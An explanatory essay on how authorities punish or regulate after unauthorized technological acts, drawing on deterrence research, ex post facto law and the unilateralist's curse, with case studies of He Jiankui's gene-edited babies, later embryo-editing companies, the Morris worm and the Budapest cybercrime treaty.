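# Sanctions and new rules after unauthorized technological acts

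## What authorities can do after an unauthorized act, and what deterrence requires

An unauthorized technological act is a deliberate technical action that affects many people, taken either without the permission that law, a regulator or a professional body required or, where no rule existed, without asking those affected. Scientists, engineers, farmers and small companies have edited the genes of human embryos, released a self-copying program onto the early internet, launched satellites after a regulator refused permission, and dumped iron into the ocean to feed plankton. Officials often learn of such an act only afterward, when they can punish the actor, write a rule for future cases, or accept the result. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence, where a single developer or state may be able to take a drastic and hard-to-reverse step without the consent of the people affected.

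A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes on an actor because of what the actor did. Authorities punish for several reasons, including retribution, but deterrence is the one that concerns people who might act next. Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two kinds in *Deterrence*, a survey of the research. In general deterrence, the threat of punishment discourages people from an act. In specific deterrence, the experience of punishment keeps the offender from doing it again. A sanction can achieve either one without the other. It can also produce displacement, where the act moves to another country, legal form or technique instead of stopping.

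### Three situations and the possible responses

What authorities can do depends largely on the law at the time of the act. Sometimes the actor broke a clear rule, as when a company is refused a licence it needs and goes ahead anyway. Sometimes the rules predate the technique and officials have to stretch one to fit, as when US investigators asked whether putting encryption software on the internet amounted to exporting munitions. Sometimes there was no rule. These situations can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the actor and the authority usually disagree about whether a rule applied.

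| Response | Who decides | Can it apply to an act already done? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or another criminal sentence | A court | Only under a law in force at the time | He Jiankui, who made gene-edited babies; Robert Morris, who wrote an internet worm (convicted, not imprisoned) |
| Fine | A regulator or court | Yes, for breach of an existing rule | Swarm Technologies, a satellite start-up |
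| Loss of post or funding | A university or funder | Yes, usually under existing terms | Martin Cline, who tried gene therapy on patients without approval |
| Dropped case | A prosecutor | Yes | Phil Zimmermann, author of the encryption program PGP |
| Ban or new criminal statute | A government or legislature | No, it binds later conduct | China's new offence after He's experiment |
| Legalisation after the fact | A government or legislature | Yes | New Zealand farmers who spread a rabbit virus |

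### Why new punishment cannot reach back

Most legal systems hold that there is no crime without prior law. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976 with 173 parties listed by the UN, makes this principle binding on states. Article 15, reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's (2013) guide to retrospective criminal laws, bars courts from convicting anyone for conduct that was not an offence under national or international law when it took place, or from imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. If the law later provides for a lighter penalty, the offender benefits from it. The article's second paragraph allows trials for acts that were already criminal under general principles recognised by the community of nations. This exception was written with atrocities in mind and would be unlikely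 to cover an unlicensed satellite.

The U.S. Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass any "ex post facto" law, meaning a law made after the fact. Courts read the ban more narrowly than its literal wording, which would rule out every law about a past event. They still follow the Supreme Court's *Calder v. Bull* (1798), a dispute over a will. A Connecticut probate court had rejected the will, the state legislature ordered a new hearing, and the family that lost the second time complained of an ex post facto law. Justice Samuel Chase answered that the clause protects people from punishment, and nobody had punished this family. He listed four kinds of forbidden law: one that punishes an act that was innocent when done, and three that, after a crime has been committed, make it more serious, increase its punishment, or loosen the rules of evidence to convict the offender.

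The Ex Post Facto Clause covers only punishment, so its reach depends on what courts count as punishment. In *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that restitution, the money a convicted offender must pay to victims, is punishment under the federal statute at issue. That statute labels restitution a penalty, and judges order it at sentencing, only after a conviction. Civil measures stay outside the clause unless a challenger offers "the clearest proof" that they are punitive in purpose or effect. A Heritage Foundation essay on the clause gives the example of New York, which revived civil claims of child abuse that had already passed their time limit. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that in 1798 "punishment" for a crime meant any coercive penalty for a public wrong, so many laws now called civil should fall under the ban.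 If a majority adopted that view, Congress would lose much of its freedom to impose backdated civil penalties on a company that acted before any rule existed. Under either view, a legislature can avoid the problem by applying the new penalty only to later offences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026) points out.

The usual justification for barring retroactive punishment is fair warning. Thomas cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who considered it cruel and unjust to punish someone who could not have foreseen that a lawful act would become unlawful. A prosecutor may still apply an older, broadly worded law to a technique that its drafters never imagined, because the law was already in force. The dispute is then over whether the wording covered the act.

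A legislature may legalise an act retroactively. Chase saw "a great and apparent difference" between making an unlawful act lawful and making an innocent one criminal, and gave pardons as an example of a retrospective law that is still just. Clemency exposes nobody to the retroactive punishment that the ex post facto clause exists to prevent. However, Chase called retrospective laws that take away other people's established rights generally unjust. After a first act, a legislature can therefore soften the criminal law for the person responsible but cannot harden it. This affects deterrence because people can take likely forgiveness into account before they act, and each act that a state legalises gives the next actor better grounds to expect it.

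### Becker's condition

The standard economic account of deterrence is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment converted into money, p for the probability of conviction, and U for the person's utility. The expected utility of the offence is then

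EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, who cares only about averages, this reduces to Y − pf. If G is the gain over the best lawful alternative, punishment deters the act when

p × f > G.

Suppose a small company would earn $500,000 more by launching a product now than by waiting a year for approval. The regulator can fine it $2 million, and the company puts the chance of a fine at 20%. The expected penalty is $400,000, so the company launches. Raising the fine to $3 million brings the expected penalty to $600,000, and the company waits. Keeping the fine at $2 million and raising the chance to 30% has the same effect. Now suppose the company owns only $1 million. It cannot lose more than that, so at a 20% chance the expected penalty cannot exceed $200,000, however large a fine the statute allows, and the regulator would have to raise the chance above 50% to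 deter it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small, or too far out of reach, to pay for the harm it may cause.

The income Y in Becker's formula is "monetary plus psychic", so G can be far larger than any sum of money at stake when a scientist acts for fame or priority, or from a conviction that the act will save lives. The size of f also varies from person to person. A professor has more to lose than most defendants by Becker's reckoning, because he observed that a prison term of a given length costs more to someone who could earn more outside, and he counted restrictions on occupation as punishments.

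The model also implies that better lawful opportunities reduce offending, so a quick and usable permit procedure should deter unauthorized acts even if penalties stay the same. The number of offences of one kind also depends partly on the penalties for competing offences, because offenders switch between them. Displacement is an example, since a heavy penalty in one jurisdiction makes a lenient one more attractive. The condition also assumes that the authority can still punish after the act has succeeded, which may not be true for some drastic uses of AI.

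### Certainty against severity

Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, so that only p × f matters to them, the state does best to let the probability of punishment (p) fall close to zero and make the fine (f) enormous, because catching people costs money and fines cost almost nothing to collect. He did not think that real offenders were risk-neutral. Judges and others with experience of the courts believed that the probability of punishment mattered more than its size, and early statistical studies supported this view. In Becker's model, that implies that offenders like risk.

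Later research supports the judges. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a review written for economists, reports that studies of police presence consistently find deterrent effects. It also reports that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on another of Nagin's 2013 reviews, describes the chance of being caught as a vastly more effective deterrent than even draconian punishment. One reason it gives is that offenders know little about the sanctions for particular crimes.

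The individual studies are more mixed than the slogan implies. In his later survey, Nagin judged five convincing. In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term made people pay. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions faced a drastically longer sentence for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group with only one. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age when adult courts take over found no convincing drop in offending, although in one the subjects estimated their risk of jail for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher after reaching that age. In Nagin's reading, deterrence requires some unpleasant consequence, but increasing its severity beyond a fairly low level adds little.

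Nagin also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on a taste for risk. A person whose arrest becomes known can lose the respect of family and friends, a job and social position, whatever the court does later, and these informal losses may far exceed the formal sentence. This seems plausible for researchers, whose careers rest on reputation, though the evidence comes from studies of other people. Nagin concludes that prison, compared with other sanctions, has no effect on reoffending or makes it slightly worse. Experts disagree about the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity, whereas Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory, because a person may want to get a punishment over with.

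This research may carry over only partly to technology. Unlike burglars, people who commit unauthorized technological acts often announce them, at a conference or in a press release, so discovery is already close to certain. It is less certain that a rule covers the act, that an authority will choose to enforce it, and that the sanction will survive a legal challenge. Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as a series of such probabilities and warns that equal changes in different ones may not deter equally. The strong evidence concerns the chance of being caught, and NIJ reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction adds to the deterrent effect. The criminological research therefore gives good reason to doubt that harsher sentences would help, but less reason to be confident that surer prosecution would.

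### The unilateralist's curse

Becker's offender seeks a private gain, but many people who act without permission believe they are doing good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why harmful acts can still occur when everyone means well. Suppose N people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if it seems beneficial on balance. Each judges its true value V with a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. If V is negative, the probability that at least one person wrongly judges it positive is 1 − F(−V)^N. With V = −1 and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, a person deciding alone makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five. Nobody in the model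 is selfish or biased. The person who acts is the one who most overrates the act, and that overestimate tends to grow with the number of people able to act. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 in the belief that a few could do little harm.

The three philosophers propose a principle of conformity, under which people share information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or at least require a larger estimated benefit before acting alone. Under their assumptions, the best rule for each of four people is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 1 instead of 0. In the example above, this cuts the chance of a mistaken act from about 50% to about 9%. An expected penalty could raise the threshold in much the same way if well-meaning actors weigh it against the public good they expect to do, but some will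 not. A higher threshold also blocks good acts, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, citing Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on that concession. In defence of their principle, the philosophers suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may once have offset an excessive deference to authority that has since weakened, at least in science.

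### How to tell whether a response deterred anyone

The test for each case is whether later actors with the same means and motive, who knew of the response, refrained, asked permission, moved elsewhere or carried on. General deterrence predicts that they would refrain or ask permission. Moving elsewhere is displacement, and carrying on means that the response failed, at least with that actor. The original actor's later conduct is a separate test, of specific deterrence.

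Each qualification in the test excludes a false positive. If nobody else had the equipment or the wish to repeat an act, the lack of a repeat does not show that the court deterred anyone. Knowledge of the punishment matters because people respond to the risk they perceive, which may have little to do with the actual risk. Pickett (2016), in *Arrested Development*, argued that researchers understood perceptions of sanctions so poorly that they should stop advising police on how best to deter offenders. Even when a case passes the test, later actors may have held back because the technique disappointed or the money ran out. With only one or two cases of each kind, there is no control group to rule out these explanations. The best evidence is therefore an actor who openly took the earlier punishment into account, or one who knew all about it and went ahead.

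## He Jiankui: a prison term, then a new crime

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. His team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. They used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. The team fabricated an ethics certificate, according to *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), a report of the verdict by the state news agency Xinhua. A second pregnancy produced a third child. The edits to the twins' DNA did not come out as planned, according to Scientific American's *CRISPR Babies Scientist Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*. Such changes can pass to a child's descendants.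 He Jiankui said that he had followed guidelines from leading American scientists and ethicists. Almost all other scientists who commented called the work dangerous and unethical.

### What Chinese law prohibited in 2018

Chinese rules already prohibited what the team did, but the penalties were slight. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies*, a legal note published soon after the announcement, traced the prohibition to two sets of rules. Ethics guidelines that two ministries issued in 2003 allowed scientists to modify embryos for research, but not to grow them for more than 14 days or implant them in a person or an animal. The guidelines contained no penalties. The health ministry's 2001 measures on assisted reproduction confined fertility procedures to approved institutions, and the technical standards under those measures prohibited genetic manipulation of human embryos for reproduction.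 An institution that broke the measures faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and the staff responsible faced administrative punishment.

The measures also mentioned criminal prosecution, but the Criminal Law contained no offence of creating gene-edited babies. The legal scholar Li writes in *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology* that before 2018 China relied on administrative rules and ethical guidelines and had no systematic body of criminal law on the subject.

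The largest possible fine, 30,000 yuan, was small compared with the cost of the project, and it would have fallen on an institution, not on He Jiankui. He Jiankui paid each participating couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000) to keep the trial confidential, according to the Chinese bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*. Each payment was more than nine times the fine. In Becker's terms, an individual faced a written penalty close to zero, while the "psychic" income from being first was large. He Jiankui hid the work while it was under way and then announced it to the world, which suggests that he expected officials to stop him beforehand but not to imprison him afterwards.

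### Dismissal, conviction and bans

The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, after provincial investigators reported their preliminary findings. He had lost his post and most of his standing among scientists almost a year before a court ruled. On 30 December 2019, the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. All three pleaded guilty.

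| Defendant | Position | Prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Former associate professor, Southern University of Science and Technology | 3 years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli | Researcher, reproductive centre of Guangdong General Hospital | 2 years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | Researcher, Third Affiliated Hospital of Shenzhen University | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan |

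Euronews (2019) reported the colleagues' fines, and Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported their positions. Both outlets report that only Qin's term was suspended. Scientific American described Zhang's as suspended too, perhaps because Xinhua's English report is ambiguous on this point.

He Jiankui's fine was a hundred times the maximum the 2001 measures set for an institution. The court found that the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain" and had "disrupted medical order". The National Health Commission also banned all three for life from performing assisted reproduction, and the Ministry of Science and Technology barred them from applying for public research money. Chemistry World describes the lifetime ban as covering both reproductive medicine and research. Unlike the prison terms, these bans do not expire, and they make a second attempt harder even for someone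 who does not fear another trial.

Lei and Qiu welcomed the bans but thought the charge "ridiculous". Article 336 of the Criminal Law punishes carrying out medical activities without a medical licence. A clinical trial can count as a medical activity, and none of the three had a licence, so they were guilty. But everyone had been alarmed because the team made heritable changes of unproven safety, with consent that Lei and Qiu considered invalid because of the secrecy and the payments, and the offence had nothing to do with that. The reported verdict did mention some of these wrongs. Lei and Qiu pointed out that these wrongs broke administrative regulations and ethical norms but no civil or criminal law. They suggested that the court listed them to fill a gap in the law, and praised it for doing so. They also complained that the court gave no explanation, which left the public with only Xinhua's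 summary. Other scientists therefore had no full judgment to show them exactly what the court had punished.

Because the charge depended on the missing licence, it would not have covered a licensed fertility doctor who knowingly did the same thing. The doctors who implanted the embryos had the right to practise, but the team had deceived them, and they did not know that the embryos had been edited. Chen Xingliang, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that even qualified doctors must not break laws and regulations, but in 2019 no criminal provision dealt specifically with a qualified doctor who implanted an edited embryo.

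The charge also limited He Jiankui's sentence. Article 336 allows at most three years in prison unless the offender seriously harms a patient's health or causes a death. The court gave him that maximum even though he had pleaded guilty, so a court that wanted to punish a similar act more heavily would have needed proof of such harm or a new law.

### The rules that followed

China's legislature was already drafting a Civil Code when the court ruled, and Lei and Qiu hoped the code would set conditions for heritable editing. The legislature adopted a more general clause, Article 1009, in May 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. Under the article, medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos must follow the law and state regulations, and must not endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest. The article gives courts a basis for civil claims but creates no crime.

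The legislature created the crime in an amendment to the Criminal Law, adopted in December 2020 and effective from 1 March 2021. The law lists it directly after illegal medical practice. It covers implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a human or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo in a human, if the circumstances are serious. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine, rising to between three and seven years if the circumstances are especially serious. A medical licence is no defence, which closes the loophole in the earlier charge. The offence does not cover editing an embryo in a dish, so laboratory research can continue under the older limits.

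In July 2024 the science ministry added an ethics guideline for research on human genome editing. It prohibits clinical research that would start a pregnancy with edited eggs, sperm or embryos, and sets out how ethics committees should review other genome-editing research. Like the guidelines of 2003, it is not a criminal statute, but people who violate its central prohibition can now be prosecuted under the offence created in 2021.

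In a case from November 2026, Chinese authorities fired two researchers and disciplined several others after a child died in an experimental gene-editing study, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Investigators found that the scientists had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates and had left the death out of their research paper. The 2021 provision did not apply because the study treated a living child and involved no edited embryo. The authorities again used dismissal, which needs no trial or new statute. The case is weak evidence about embryo editing, but it suggests that He Jiankui's punishment did not make Chinese gene-editing researchers in general more open about danger.

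### Whether the new crime was retrospective

The court convicted He Jiankui in December 2019 under an article that had been in the Criminal Law since 1997. The legislature adopted the new offence a year later, and it took effect in March 2021, while he was still serving his sentence. People sometimes describe it as retrospective legislation that justified his jailing, which is wrong given these dates. Chinese criminal law also follows the general ban on retroactive punishment, so the new provision could not have lengthened his term and applies only to implantations from March 2021 onwards.

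A better objection is that the court stretched an old offence to cover something its drafters had not imagined. He Jiankui had some warning. The technical standards plainly prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, and his team forged an ethics certificate, so it knew that it needed one. The Library of Congress reported that soon after the announcement, a Chinese lawyer suggested illegal medical practice as a possible charge, along with endangering public safety. That was too late to warn him, but it shows that the court's reading was not far-fetched. He could have known that the act was unlawful, but it is less clear that he could have known it carried three years in prison, when the rules written for his field provided for nothing worse than a small fine and administrative punishment.

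### Rebrikov's plans, and He Jiankui after prison

Chinese scientists expected the sentences to deter others, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. By December 2026 nobody had publicly announced another birth from an edited embryo. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote a book on the case, told the Financial Times for *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity to do it".

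In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he was considering implanting edited embryos, as He Jiankui had done. He first proposed to disable the same gene, CCR5, to keep women with HIV from passing on the virus, and later turned to couples whose children would all inherit a form of deafness. He Jiankui had already lost his job and was under criminal investigation by June, but this did not stop Rebrikov from announcing his plans. Rebrikov also said, however, that he would seek official approval first. He did so, but in October 2019 Russia's health ministry declared clinical use premature, and he did not go ahead. The Shenzhen court had not yet ruled, so its sentences cannot explain his restraint.

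He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and went back to gene editing, but not to implanting embryos. In a 2024 conversation with *MIT Technology Review*, which the Genetic Literacy Project (2024) summarised, he said he was in Hainan working on treatments for genetic diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which wastes the muscles. He planned to experiment only on mice, monkeys and human embryos that could not develop into a baby. Chinese and American companies that he would not name were funding him. He said he had refused offers of money to continue his earlier work in countries with lax rules.

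This looks like specific deterrence, since he had the skill and willing backers and did not repeat the act. He showed little sign of having changed his mind. His account on X, which his then partner, the Canadian entrepreneur Cathy Tie, ran for a time, joked about editing embryos and about going to prison for it. One plausible reason for his restraint is fear of a second sentence, which in China could now be up to seven years. Another is that he may have had no way to try. He is banned from fertility work, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* recounts that Tie wrote in May 2025 that China would not let him leave the country. A travel restriction stops only the person it covers from taking the work abroad. If his account of the offers from abroad is right, other people were ready to pay for a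 repeat after seeing what had happened to him.

### The American companies

Commercial interest appeared about five years after the verdict. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026) that he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take it to the clinic until several companies emerged in 2025. The gap could reflect a deterrent effect that wore off, but better editing tools and new investors would explain it equally well. Mikhalchenko himself guessed that some people might know more than academic scientists did.

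Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan founded one of these companies, Bootstrap Bio, after writing a widely read essay under pen names about editing adults' genes to make them smarter, according to a Bloomberg report that Jewish World Review republished. On its website, the company asks why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". Denecke has said that it was considering gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. Preventive presents itself more cautiously, with the stated goal of finding out whether editing before birth can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington calls such editing potentially "one of the most important health technologies of the century" in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November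 2025 that Preventive was also considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

Tie is the clearest test of whether He Jiankui's punishment deterred others, because hardly anyone knew more about it, and it did not stop her from pursuing embryo editing. After her relationship with He Jiankui ended in 2025, she and Eriona Hysolli, a former Harvard researcher, started Manhattan Genomics to edit human embryos. When that company closed, she launched another, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. Kleeman (2026), in *‘There is no way to stop this’*, describes her as determined to do what He Jiankui went to prison for. According to an article listed by the Center for Genetics and Society, an opinion piece Tie published in *Trends in Genetics* in September 2026 brought new scrutiny to heritable editing.

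However, she is pursuing it differently. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States, under independent ethics oversight and within federal and state rules. It also intends to offer mitochondrial replacement, which gives an embryo healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) from a donor egg, but only if legislators authorise it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against embryo editing, Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibitions through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments that regulators have not approved. Unlike He Jiankui, who forged his approval, Tie is looking for a law that would permit her work. His example may have influenced that choice, but an American company would have reason to seek legal cover anyway, and China's new offence does not threaten a company that works only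 in the United States.

### Other reasons why nobody has repeated it

The main legal obstacle in the United States predates He Jiankui's experiment. Since late 2015, Congress's annual spending laws have included a rider, known as the Aderholt Amendment, that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with gene-edited embryos. A company may not test a new biological product on people until it has submitted a plan to the FDA and the waiting period for objections has passed. Under the rider, the FDA must treat any plan involving a heritable edit as if it had never received it, so the waiting period never starts and the trial cannot lawfully begin. Private laboratories may still edit embryos as long as nobody implants them.

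The rider has probably restrained American companies more than the Chinese sentence has, because their plans respond to it. Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the rider. Tie's interest in Right to Try laws and the suggestions of working abroad are attempts to get around it. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and allowed time for public discussion. But it depends on Congress renewing it, and it prevents a company with a good safety case from presenting that case to the regulator.

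Safety is still an unsolved problem, and it would hold back a careful company even if no law applied. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits them differently, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may look correct while the rest of the embryo is damaged. In 2020 the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm before implantation that every cell was correct. Newer tools are more precise. In June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported using base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in human embryos with relatively high efficiency, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The researchers still called clinical use premature, as Scientific American also reported.

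People in the field disagree about how long the remaining work will take. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months, and raised the idea of implanting embryos in another country. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, guessed three to five years. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy estimated that it would take much more than a decade. They also called for a 10-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

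Money and personal quarrels have mattered too. Bootstrap Bio was still looking for funds in June 2025. Preventive is under less financial pressure because Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in it. Manhattan Genomics closed because its founders fell out. Hysolli said the break concerned an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, and Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. Neither explanation involves fear of prosecution. The medical market is also tiny, because most couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. By a 2019 estimate covering 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who are almost certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. Berry concluded that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, for which the scientific and political case is much weaker.

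Third parties can sometimes restrain an act by refusing to provide the help it requires. The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre, licenses important CRISPR patents. Its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification (genetic changes that pass to descendants), and companies must accept this condition to get commercial rights. The control is incomplete, because non-profit institutions and government agencies need no written licence for internal research, and a patent holder may struggle to enforce its terms in a distant country.

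There is little direct evidence that people fear He Jiankui's fate. A journalist in Boston wrote in 2026, in a passage reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that some scientists privately favoured a more liberal approach to embryo editing but were too timid to say so in public, and were "no doubt mindful" of his imprisonment. The journalist was guessing, as "no doubt" indicates, and the guess concerns what scientists are willing to say, not what they would do in a laboratory. A scientist in Boston might also keep quiet to protect grants or a reputation. Deterrence is more plausible in China, where anyone who repeated the experiment would face a specific offence, a known precedent and a government willing to prosecute. But without testimony from a Chinese scientist who considered repeating it and decided against it, the absence of another case could equally mean that nobody there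 wanted to try.

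## The Morris worm: a first conviction, and what later measurements show about computer crime

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was, and he designed the worm to spread widely while using little of each machine's processing time. But he underestimated how often it would reinfect the same computers. Copies accumulated, and many machines slowed to a halt or crashed. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) estimates that within 24 hours the worm had reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online.

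Morris released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise its origin, which suggests he expected trouble if anyone traced it. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), universities, military sites and medical research centres each spent from $200 to more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

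### Whether he had to intend the damage

American prosecutors had a recent law written for computers, whereas the Shenzhen court had to fit an old offence to He Jiankui's experiment. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or kept legitimate users out, if losses reached $1,000 in a year. A jury found Morris guilty. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* describes the conviction as a legal first.

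On appeal, Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so the government had to prove that he meant to cause a loss. Congressional committee reports gave him some support. The Senate report described the provision as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and the House report called the offence "malicious damage". The government relied on a change in the law's wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the government's reading and upheld the conviction.

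The court also rejected his claim that he had merely exceeded the access he had through accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The worm guessed passwords and exploited flaws to enter computers where he had no account. In 1996 another appeals court likewise refused to require an intent to cause damage, as Kerr notes in the NYU Law Review.

Under this reading, someone who breaks in deliberately is guilty even if they caused the damage by miscalculating. A law that required intent to cause harm would probably have excused Morris, and it would not cover many unauthorized technological acts, because the people responsible often don't expect to cause harm.

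### A light sentence and an emergency team

The offence carried up to five years in prison. The judge gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and made him pay the costs of his supervision. The fine was less than a fifth of what the worm cost the worst-hit site. Cornell had suspended him in 1989, before his trial. He Jiankui's university would also act before the court did, thirty years later. The harm to Morris's career did not last. He earned a doctorate at Harvard, co-founded an online-shop company that Yahoo bought in 1998, and became a professor at MIT.

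Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the first computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Verdict, a technology news site, attributes the decision to the damage the worm had caused. The centre's staff took reports of attacks, found people who could repair the flaws, and circulated warnings. Administrators had no such central contact when the worm spread in November 1988. A response team limits the damage from later worms even if the threat of prison does not deter the people who write them.

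Morris's conviction is poor evidence of deterrence. He released no second worm, but he had not wanted the first one to crash anything, so he might not have released another even without punishment. Worms did not cause disruption on a similar scale again for about a decade. In that time administrators repaired the flaws he had used, CERT began its work, and perhaps few people had both the skill and the wish to copy him. Any of these could explain the gap. The conviction did not stop the people who released large worms later. One of them, a student in the Philippines, released the ILOVEYOU worm in 2000 and escaped trial because his country had no law against it at the time.

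Nobody can count the people who considered writing a worm after 1990 and decided against it. Deterrence is easier to measure for common offences, because researchers can compare thousands of attacks before and after a change in enforcement.

### A treaty that moved some attacks elsewhere

Most of the measurements concern denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or network with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, commits its members to make such attacks a crime and to help one another investigate them, for example by preserving stored data.

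Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, examined attacks on 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries enforced the treaty during that period, starting at different times. This let the researchers compare each one before and after enforcement began, while allowing for its own trend and for anything that affected all countries on the same day. Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. A summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works, reports a fall of up to 68.7% in countries that accepted the treaty in full. Countries that opted out of some duties of international cooperation saw no such decline, which suggests that attackers cared more about whether foreign police could trace them than about what the law prohibited.

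The effect also took time to appear. In 2004 the enforcing countries had about 28% more victims than the model otherwise predicted, and in 2005 there was no clear difference. They then had an estimated 22% fewer victims in 2006 and 2007, and about 34% fewer in 2008. Police may have needed a few years to learn to use the treaty, but the mix of members also changed as more countries joined. Governments chose when to join, so other improvements in policing could account for part of the decline.

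Some of the attacks moved to countries outside the treaty. The number of victims rose there, especially, it seems, in countries whose networks had close links to member countries. This makes the size of the effect harder to judge. If an attacker switches from a target in a member country to one outside, the gap between the two groups widens by two attacks while the world total stays the same. In a separate test, Hui and colleagues compared countries that began enforcing in 2006 with countries that never did, and their estimate works out to a 44% fall. Attacks that moved outside the treaty cannot inflate the result for the 23 enforcing countries alone, which is a fall of about 16%.

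These numbers are counts of victims, whose attackers may live anywhere. In an earlier working paper, *Cyber Attacks* (2009), Wang and Kim used data from 62 countries to estimate that joining the treaty cut the attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. By January 2025 the treaty had 78 parties, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), so attackers now have fewer countries outside the treaty to operate from than they did in 2008.

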